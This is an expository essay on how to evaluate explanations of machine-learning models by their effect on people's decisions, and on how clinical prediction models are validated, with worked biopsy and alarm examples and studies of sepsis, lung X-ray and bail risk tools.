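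Davis and colleagues support the first premise, arguing that explanations have no intrinsic value. Researchers can compare a model's predictions with the truth, but they usually have no correct explanation to compare its explanations with. Davis and colleagues liken explanations to charts, which researchers test by seeing what people can do with them.

Much research ignores the second premise, obvious as it sounds. At a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties for judging them, drawn from 160 publications (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*). Their report of the seminar concludes that the criteria must depend on the context of use. With so many properties available, a developer who chooses the measure after building the explanation can nearly always find one on which it does well.

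*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to research on how neural networks work internally. Its checklist starts with a specific problem and audience, then moves to the action the findings would support. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings. The paper also criticizes researchers for comparing explanation methods with one another and not with simpler ways of getting the same result. In one benchmark it cites, prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods based on the models' internal workings.

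A developer can apply this before running any experiment. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends stating which information should lead to which user action. For the biopsy display, the developer might write that a negative score for calcium should prompt the clinician to look up an older scan. If nobody can name an action for the other scores, they probably don't belong on the screen.

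Orgad and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this argument when they discuss David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research, because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. A developer who looks at heat maps without a plan and notices that they keep highlighting the hospital's name has learned something valuable that no measure chosen in advance would have captured. The conclusion therefore applies only to the claim that an explanation helps somebody do something, and people can still explore without making that claim.

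### Usefulness or trust

For a long time, researchers usually evaluated explanations by measuring trust. Davis and colleagues trace this habit to the recommender systems of the early 2000s, which suggested films or products. Their builders understood the algorithms and wanted customers to accept the suggestions, so they considered an explanation good if it raised acceptance. Neural networks later puzzled even their own builders, who needed explanations to find faults, but researchers kept measuring trust.

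Davis and colleagues object to measuring trust in short experiments mainly because a designer can raise trust directly, with a display that hides the system's weaknesses. In one study of heat maps that they cite, participants expected the system to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent. They think trust should grow out of experience with a system that works, so researchers should measure it only over long periods, in real use, and for the system as a whole. Short experiments should instead measure utility, meaning how well people do the task that the explanation is for. They suggest tasks for five uses of explanations, and for each task they would compare a group that gets the explanation with one that doesn't.

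| Use | Task | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Say why the model got a case wrong | Causes correctly identified, when the researchers already know them |
| Choosing a model | Pick the model that will do better on new cases | Correct choices |
| Understanding a model | Predict its output for a new case | Correct predictions |
| Deciding with a model | Accept or reject its advice | Correct final decisions |
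| Challenging a decision | Say what would change the result, or whether the data were wrong | Correct answers |

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the collapsed-lung study, radiologists were better at predicting the classifier's answer than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that asking people how much they trust a model only measures what they perceive. Researchers should vary how trustworthy the model is and check whether the explanation raises trust in the better model and lowers it in the worse one. They should look at what people do as well as what they say.

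This answers the objection, because an explanation that raised trust in both models would fail the test. It also leaves little disagreement, because telling a good model from a bad one has a right answer and is close to the second row of the table.

### What an explanation could be worth

Counting correct decisions does not show whether a two-point rise in the score from an explanation is a poor result or nearly all that anyone could have gained. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal reasoner.

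They start with a decision task like the one for the spot on the scan, with actions $a$, truths $y$ and a utility $u(a,y)$, and add the probability of each truth before anyone looks at the case. Let $X$ be all the features of a case, including any that only the person can see. The ideal reasoner knows how often each truth goes with each set of features and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is the rational benchmark:

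$$R_X=\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,y)\mid X\big]\Big].$$

Without any information about individual cases, the best it can do is to take the same action every time. That score is the baseline:

$$R_0=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,y)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues then define three values.

- The theoretic value, $R_X-R_0$, is the most that anyone could gain by telling one case from another.
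- The human-complementary value, $R_X-R_H$, is the part of that gain that people's decisions don't already contain. Here $R_H$ is the ideal reasoner's score when it sees only what people decided without the explanation.
- The behavioural value, $B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$, is the difference the explanation actually makes to people's average score.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage because if the value is tiny, researchers can tell before recruiting anyone that the task is a bad one for testing any explanation.

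$R_H$ measures what people already know. Their raw score can't, because it doesn't separate missing information from bad use of information. A clinician who got every case backwards would score terribly, but an ideal reasoner could get every case right by reversing her decisions.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Most explanations are computed from the features and the advice. If $\hat{Y}$ is the advice and $Z$ the explanation, then $Z$ is a function of $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, and an ideal reasoner who has those two could work it out unaided. Any strategy that uses the explanation has an equally good counterpart that doesn't, so

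$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z}=R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

Guo and colleagues prove this using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal can never make it more informative about the truth. By the same reasoning, if $X$ includes everything the model used, then $R_{X,\hat{Y}}=R_X$, and the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the model's advice either.

No clinician is in that position. She sees the same scan as the model, but she hasn't memorised how every pattern of pixels relates to cancer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless. It shows that anyone who expects one to help must be assuming that the reader falls short of the ideal, and should be able to say where. (It also assumes that the person can see every input. If the model had drawn on a five-year-old scan that the clinician couldn't open, an explanation mentioning that scan could tell even a perfect reasoner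 something new.)

Guo and colleagues consider a few ways in which people fall short. A radiologist who misses the ragged edge is using less information than the scan contains, and highlighting the edge restores something she could have seen for herself. Another clinician judges the risk correctly but picks the wrong action at the end of a long shift. An explanation could help her decide whether the advice is right, for example if it highlights the features she would have looked at. She is then judging whether the explanation is plausible, which protects her only if the explanation is also faithful. Someone who knows nothing about lung cancer can't make this check, and will benefit only if the display gives information about the answer itself, such as the probability that the advice is correct.

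### Biopsies in two groups

An invented example shows how the values are related. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while deciding against a biopsy always has a payoff of 0.5. With these payoffs, a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.5. This is far higher than the 0.10 threshold used earlier, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Half the patients belong to a group with a risk of 0.7, and half to a group with a risk of 0.1.

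A biopsy for everyone would score 0.4, the average risk, and a biopsy for no one would score 0.5. The better of these gives $R_0=0.5$. The ideal reasoner does biopsies only in the high-risk group and scores 0.7 there and 0.5 in the other group, which gives $R_X=0.6$. The theoretic value is the difference, $R_X-R_0=0.10$.

Without an explanation, clinicians biopsy 90 per cent of the high-risk group and 30 per cent of the low-risk group. With an explanation, the rate in the low-risk group falls to 10 per cent.

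| Group | Risk | Biopsies without explanation | Score | Biopsies with explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 0.7 | 90% | 0.68 | 90% | 0.68 |
| Low-risk | 0.1 | 30% | 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| All | 0.4 | 60% | 0.53 | 50% | 0.57 |

The score for the low-risk group without the explanation, for instance, is $0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.5=0.38$. The behavioural value is $0.57-0.53=0.04$.

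An ideal reasoner who saw only the clinicians' decisions would find the disease in 55 per cent of the patients they chose for biopsy and in 17.5 per cent of the rest. Only the first figure is above 50 per cent, so the reasoner would follow every decision and score the same 0.53 as the clinicians. The most there was to gain, the human-complementary value, is therefore $0.60-0.53=0.07$, and the explanation achieved 0.04 of it. Of the remaining 0.03, 0.02 comes from needless biopsies in the low-risk group and 0.01 from high-risk patients who should have had a biopsy but didn't.

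The clinicians could prefer a different display even though it helped them less. Suppose it used alarming colours, and they responded by biopsying the whole high-risk group and half of the low-risk group. They would score 0.50, the same as if they had done no biopsies.

The result depends on the payoffs as much as on the patients. If the payoff for deciding against a biopsy were only 0.05, a biopsy would be right for both groups. $R_X$ and $R_0$ would both be 0.4, and no explanation could improve on testing everybody. A developer can't know whether an explanation could improve decisions without asking how bad a needless biopsy is.

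When people disagree about the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold between acting and not acting. If one explanation carries at least as much information as another at every threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice between them.

They also applied the same payoffs to real chest X-rays, where the disease was heart trouble as indicated by two blood tests. Because no two X-rays are identical, a naive calculation would credit the ideal reasoner with perfect knowledge of every patient. To avoid this, they grouped similar cases and checked the results on cases they had held back. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then calculated how much an ideal reasoner could gain from seeing the explanation alone, without the X-ray. Similar past cases were worth more than LIME or SHAP scores, but all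 fell well short of 0.12. Most of the possible benefit would therefore have to come from explanations that help a doctor get more out of the X-ray itself. It is unknown whether they do, because no doctor took part and the "human" decisions came from applying fixed rules to radiologists' written reports.

Adding the clinicians' decisions to the model's inputs also tests whether the clinicians know something that isn't in those inputs, as with the recent pneumonia and the blood thinners. If the ideal reasoner's score rises, they do, and the benchmark has to include their decisions or it will be set too low.

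### Telling participants what counts

Researchers can conclude that people decided badly only if they gave those people a chance to decide well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, hold that participants must receive enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the best answer, including the scoring rule and some way of knowing how likely each outcome is. Researchers must also judge a decision by what the person could have known. A clinician who does a biopsy when the risk is 0.7 has decided well under the payoffs above, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

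Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent experiments on AI advice. Seven dealt with perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to recommended music. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the task. Only seven judged answers by the same rule they used to reward them. Participants who are paid a flat fee and not told whether missing a case is worse than a false alarm will make up their own rule.

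Researchers can still compare people with and without an explanation. If chance determined who got one, the difference in their answers is an effect of the explanation. But the researchers can't tell whether either group was biased, or how far it fell short of what was possible.

When the task is well defined, researchers can measure how much of the shortfall comes from each source. People may initially misjudge how common the disease is, fail to take in what is on the screen, revise their estimate by too much or too little, or choose an action that doesn't match their own estimate. An explanation that makes the scan easier to read won't help a clinician whose error comes from misjudging how harmful biopsies are.

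### Fake hotel reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two published experiments. In one, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid workers. A simple model that added up weights for the words in a review was right about 87 per cent of the 320 test reviews. Each version of the experiment had 80 online participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

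People working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy rose to 61.9 per cent when they saw the model's label, and to 69.7 per cent when the label came with two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. A heat map shading the ten words with the largest weights brought it to 72.5 per cent.

Lai and Tan also made heat maps that shaded ten words at random. People followed the model's label on 78.7 per cent of reviews with the real heat map and on 73.4 per cent with the random one. The difference is statistically significant, so the choice of shaded words had some effect. But random shading also made people follow the label significantly more often than when they saw the label alone. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, real heat maps added 0.10 to accuracy compared with the label alone, examples added 0.08, and random heat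 maps added 0.07. The confidence intervals for real and random heat maps overlap.

Why would meaningless shading help? The model was right far more often than the participants, and people who saw only its label left much of its accuracy unused. Anything that made them follow it more often was bound to raise their score. Suppose people with the real heat map had followed the label on 78.7 per cent of reviews without any sense of when it was wrong. They would have been right on

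$$0.787\times0.87+0.213\times0.13\approx 0.71$$

of the reviews, and they were in fact right on 0.725. Nearly all of their accuracy is what indiscriminate following would produce. Lai and Tan did find that people followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones in every version, but with the real heat map that difference was not statistically significant.

The gain of 0.10 is real, and a company that wanted to catch more fake reviews could reasonably use the heat maps. But the gain is poor evidence that people understood the model or could catch its mistakes. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same push to follow it would have lowered their accuracy. An experiment that compares people only with and without an explanation can't show whether the explanation helped them understand the model or just persuaded them to follow it. It therefore needs something like a placebo,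 and random shading is a good one. It should also test a simple alternative to explanations. When Lai and Tan showed people the label and a statement that the model was about 87 per cent accurate, with no explanation, they reached 74.6 per cent accuracy.

Shading that had nothing to do with the model was nearly as useful as shading that described it. This is a reason to consider faithfulness even when the goal is usefulness. Stumpf and colleagues would check that an explanation is faithful to the model before running any study with users.

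### Why the other experiment found so little

In the second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including highlights chosen by an expert. The behavioural values were between 0.00 and 0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0.00 for beers.

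The framework attributes the difference to how well people could decide without explanations. In the hotel task, their decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so most of it remained to be gained. Examples and real heat maps could each have supplied between 26 and 39 per cent of the missing value on their own. In the book review task, one kind of explanation contained about half of the theoretic value by itself, but none of the four kinds added much to what people had already decided. For example, a highlight on "wonderful" is strong evidence that a review is positive, but people who have read the review already know that.

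Guo and colleagues conclude that the framework would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment began. However, they did the calculation afterwards, knowing the outcome, and there were only two experiments. The information in an explanation also doesn't account for the effect of the random heat maps, which seems to have come from making the label more persuasive. Still, it is easy to follow the practical advice to try the task on a small group without explanations, and see what they get wrong, before choosing what to explain.

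### Reading features inside a model

Guo and colleagues also tested explanations meant for auditors. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The task was to read a prompt and a model's response, and judge whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments. The explanations described in words one to five of the most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity inside a model into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content.

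In theory, an ideal reasoner using only an explanation with three features could get almost all the value that the task offered, and a fourth or fifth feature added almost nothing. The measured gain in accuracy was far smaller: zero with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The judge therefore used little of the available information. The gain kept rising after the third feature, which suggests that an imperfect reader benefits from repetition that an ideal one doesn't need.

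The judge, however, was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which also wrote the feature descriptions. The result shows that this model used the features poorly. Human auditors might do better or worse, and they might need different descriptions.

### Building an explanation around the measure

If researchers choose the measure of impact first, they can use it to shape the explanation as well as test it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* describes an attempt to do this for house prices. SHAP divides a prediction among its features, whereas the new method shows how much each feature contributed to the value that the prediction adds to people's own judgements. Computing this requires judgements that people made without the model.

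In the experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six features, giving them names like "Feature X" and rescaling their values, so that participants could not interpret them. One model used all six features, the other used only the four that people could understand, and the two were about equally accurate.

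With the model that used all six features, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores made no real difference, at 5.88 points. Highlighting the features on which the model had information that people lacked brought the reduction to 6.94 points. With the model that used only the four familiar features, the reduction with the same highlights was just 5.31 points.

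One percentage point is a modest improvement, and the researchers created the gap in participants' knowledge themselves, as a proof of concept. In a hospital, the model and the clinician each have knowledge that the other lacks, and the gap differs from one clinician to the next. The comparison with SHAP is still informative, because the scores described the model, while participants needed to know when its prediction should change their minds.

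### When there is no right answer to score

The framework needs a truth to score decisions against, and in some tasks there isn't one, or nobody will ever learn it.

Often the truth exists, but the decision prevents anyone from collecting the data that would reveal it. Stumpf and colleagues give the example of loans: a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Biopsies are similar, but the payoffs in the example above hide the problem because deciding against a biopsy always scores 0.5, whether the patient was spared a pointless needle or had a cancer that went unnoticed. A hospital could follow up untested patients for a year or two, and a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. These remedies cost money, and in medicine choosing patients for biopsy at random may be unethical.

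More data would not help with other questions, such as which song someone ought to like, because there is no hidden fact to find. Fairness is harder still, because it depends partly on how people were treated, whatever the result. Stumpf and colleagues mention whether the people affected received adequate information and whether the procedure itself was fair, neither of which a table of actions and truths captures. Someone can measure whether applicants received and understood the information, but has to defend the choice of that measure on moral grounds.

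Hullman and colleagues also discuss value collapse, the worry that giving people one clear target can crowd out the variety of things they care about. They reply that describing the task vaguely doesn't solve this, because differences in participants' answers will mostly reflect different guesses about what the researcher wants. They say researchers interested in people's values should study them openly and not call any of the answers mistakes. This is a good reply for experiments, but it is less convincing for hospitals, where a manager who has a score for biopsies and none for a patient's peace of mind may start to manage by the score.

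So the argument from purpose to measure survives, but measured decision quality is the right measure only for some purposes.

### Explanations that people are owed

A deeper objection is that some people are entitled to an explanation whether or not it improves anything. European law gives the refused phone customer this right, and the ICO guidance says that people need to understand the reasons behind a decision, including one a person made with a machine's help. Nobody would think a company could defend withholding an explanation by citing a trial that found explanations had no effect on the quality of credit decisions.

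Part of this objection suggests another purpose for explanations, with its own measure. Davis and colleagues call people subject to a model's decisions "imposed users", and propose testing whether an explanation helps them spot wrong data or see what would change the result. This test could identify explanations that technically comply with the law but help nobody. It might also show that people need information other than the reasons for a decision. An applicant who understands a decision perfectly still can't challenge it without knowing whom to contact for a review by a person, which the ICO includes in a separate "responsibility explanation".

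The rest of the objection stands. If the test showed that explanations never helped a customer win an appeal, the firm would have a reason to explain better, but it wouldn't be free to stop explaining. A firm can use measurement to compare ways of meeting its duty to explain, but no behavioural value, even one near zero, can settle whether the duty exists. That depends on what a firm or a hospital owes to the people it makes decisions about.

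The two considerations can support different decisions about the same explanation. Suppose a plain-language list of reasons makes clinicians slightly worse at choosing biopsies, because they find it too convincing, but the patient has a right to see it. The hospital could then leave the list off the clinician's screen and include it in the patient's letter.

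## What validation establishes

A patient can't learn how often the model is right about people like him from a letter listing the reasons for a biopsy. For that he needs validation, which always concerns a particular use in a particular setting. The biopsy model might be validated, for example, for advising on spots of a certain size at a certain hospital with that hospital's scanners.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, complain that researchers use the word "validation" inconsistently and that readers take "validated" as a mark of approval. The label may mean only that someone ran a study, and the model may have performed badly in it.

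Engineers also check whether a system meets its specification, which they call verification. Suppose the specification requires the biopsy model to read files from three makes of scanner, return a number between 0 and 1, and display "biopsy" at 0.10 or above. A tester can confirm all of this without knowing whether any patient had cancer. A model that passes can still be useless if the specification was wrong or the patients are unlike those it was built on. A model can also fail because of a bug that might barely affect its accuracy, such as one that flips every scan left to right.

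Validation needs the truth about many patients, whereas an explanation needs neither that nor a specification.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Discrimination is how well a model's outputs separate people who have a condition from people who don't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called the AUC or AUROC. Pick at random one patient with cancer, whose output is $b_1$, and one without, whose output is $b_0$. Ignoring ties,

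$$c = P(b_1 > b_0).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every patient with cancer scored higher than every patient without it.

Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and what happens. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every output $b$,

$$P(y=1 \mid b) = b.$$

A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. If a fault halved all the biopsy model's outputs, the ranking of patients and the c-statistic would stay the same, but a patient whose output should be 0.16 would get 0.08, below the 0.10 threshold, and would miss a biopsy. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated across the whole population but couldn't distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

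A c-statistic also does not measure how many cases a model catches at the threshold people use. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested an opioid risk score from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, in three health systems. Its c-statistic was 0.815, which they call excellent. But the score had marked as high-risk only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder in the following year.

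### Testing on the model's own population

Validation has four steps, each of which supports a stronger claim than the one before:

- Internal validation estimates performance in the population that supplied the model's data.
- External validation tests the model on data from other places or times.
- Monitoring tracks its performance after people start using it.
- An impact study compares decisions or outcomes with and without it.

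(This isn't a timetable. A hospital would ideally see an impact study before it deployed anything widely.)

Internal validation is necessary because a model partly fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. The c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 for models built on small samples and tested on the same patients. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815.

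Many researchers hold back a random part of the data to test the model. Collins and colleagues advise against this unless the dataset is very large, because it leaves less data for building the model and too little for testing it. Researchers may also be tempted to repeat the split until the result looks good.

They prefer bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats, and builds a model on it by the same procedure. That model usually scores better on its own sample than on the original patients, and the difference measures its optimism. The researcher repeats this about 500 times and subtracts the average optimism from the original model's score.

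### The same alarm in two places

A hospital cannot learn about patients who were never in the data by resampling it, however many times it does so. A hypothetical alarm shows how much that can matter. The alarm goes off for 90 per cent of patients who are ill (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of those who aren't (its specificity). A specialist hospital, where 20 per cent of patients are ill, and a general clinic, where 2 per cent are, each use it on 1,000 people.

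| | Specialist hospital | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

With sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and a share $\pi$ of patients who are ill, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-t)(1-\pi)}.$$

The alarm is the same in both places. A doctor who learned to act on it at the specialist hospital would be wrong five times out of six when acting on it at the clinic. If the screen also displayed "69 per cent" with every alarm, that figure would be well calibrated at the hospital but far too high at the clinic, even though the alarm's discrimination is the same in both.

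*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues against treating validation as a test that a model passes once, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

In a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, 26 per cent of the patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. At those rates, 76 per cent of the invented alarm's alerts would be correct at the cancer centres and 50 per cent at the others. Even that is optimistic, because the example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and in reality they change too. All the ovarian cancer models were worse at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours outside the cancer centres. Such drops can occur partly because some hospitals' patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk.

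A neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, pain and other respects, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently been relying on how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures, which might differ at another hospital.

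The effect of time is clearest in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In a study of operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk of death rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no steady decline, so monitoring discrimination alone would have missed the growing overprediction.

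The title of Van Calster and colleagues' paper is stronger than their argument requires. They accept that good calibration in a precise enough study supports using the risk estimates in the setting studied, and a hospital mostly wants to know about its own setting. They advise validating a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it. Local validation can be slow, because they quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 2 per cent of patients are ill, a hospital would need 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

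### How often anyone checks

The Tufts PACE registry contains 1,382 models for predicting outcomes in cardiovascular disease, published between 1990 and March 2015. By March 2017, nobody had externally validated 807 of them, or 58 per cent. In the external validations that had been done, the median c-statistic was 0.73, compared with 0.77 on the original data. The typical model lost 11 per cent of its margin over chance, which is a c-statistic of 0.5. The loss was about 4 per cent when the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17 per cent when the resemblance was distant. The more elaborate version of EuroSCORE, the registry's most frequently tested model, had 94 external validations, with c-statistics from 0.48 to 0.90.

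More recent figures are not much better. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use and found that 27 per cent had been externally validated. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, found that 12 of 103 had been externally validated, none of the 12 by independent researchers. Independence probably matters, because models in the cardiovascular registry did noticeably better when the external test appeared in the same paper as the model.

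The typical loss is smaller in intensive care. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that the AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 on external data, though it fell by more than 0.05 in about half the studies.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and obtained 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average of 0.65, with individual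 hospitals ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic replied, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the pooled studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair point, since hospitals can tune the second version to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that the second version had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems and outperformed the old version at all of them.

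The new results also show the base-rate problem in practice. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The model had its best AUROC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its specificity was 96 per cent. But only 1.8 per cent of the patients analysed there had sepsis, and 20 per cent of the flagged patients had it. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC (0.85) and specificity (88 per cent) were lower, but sepsis was more common, at 6.4 per cent, and 26 per cent of the flagged patients had it. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold could easily miss patients or give its staff too many alarms.

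A validation result also depends on what is counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and an evaluator can judge either each patient's whole stay or each separate score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same model on the same data had an AUC of 0.86 by hospitalisation and 0.62 by prediction. Counting by prediction gave about 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

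Models don't always perform worse at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, took a sepsis model built at Duke University's hospitals and tested it at four new sites, where its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. Nobody could have known this without testing the model at those sites.

### When good predictions do harm

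When clinicians act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that evaluators use to check it. If the model correctly identifies patients heading for a heart attack and their doctors prevent some of the attacks, it will appear to overestimate risk. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the opposite case. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients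 it would have helped.

As an invented example, suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour and that, when everyone received treatment, 60 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group survived six months. After the hospital adopts the model, survival stays at 60 per cent in the slow group but falls to 25 per cent in the fast group. The extra deaths make the model look more accurate, because its c-statistic, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.68 (with ties counted as half).

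The hospital mistook a forecast of survival for a forecast of how much the treatment would help. External validation wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because the forecast was correct. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simple setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for the treatment decision, because if the old predictions still hold for every group, the new treatment policy hasn't changed anyone's outcome.

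### Faster reports, same wait

An accurate model can also make no difference because something else is delaying patients' care. The LungIMPACT trial tested software that checks chest X-rays for abnormalities and moves suspicious ones to the front of the reporting queue. The software had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*.

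*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The software reordered the queue on randomly chosen days. The median wait for a report was 34 hours on those days and 47 hours on the others. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. Among the 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

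A saving of 13 hours is small compared with a wait of six weeks. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study sped up the X-ray report and also changed what happened after it.

The software's findings were available on all days, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they helped radiologists read the X-rays. Some results suggest that they could have. In 53 of the cancers, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal. But the software and the radiologists disagreed on 30 per cent of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing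 to act on in 21,511. A radiologist who always deferred to the software would have sent many healthy people for scans.

Hospitals need to validate the clinician and the machine together, because they can't tell from the machine's error rate which of its errors she will catch, or which of her own correct judgements she will abandon.

### Risk scores in bail hearings

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report this kind of test in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The scores are based on the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history,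 and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and recommendation only in a randomly chosen subset of hearings.

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decisions for cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this. The judge can make two errors: releasing someone who then gets into trouble, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of it. Let $q$ be the share of all arrestees who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Then

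$$\text{error rate} = P(\text{released, trouble}) + q - P(\text{released, no trouble}).$$

The court's records contain both probabilities but not $q$, so the researchers can't calculate either error rate. But because cases were randomly assigned to come with advice, $q$ should be the same in both groups. It then cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other, which lets them estimate the difference.

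The advice made the judge agree with the tool somewhat more often, but the decisions were about as accurate as without it. Even more agreement would probably not have helped. The tool did not decide any group of cases alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate limits on how well it would have done. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, its recommendations had a significantly higher error rate than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have required bail from more people who didn't need it.

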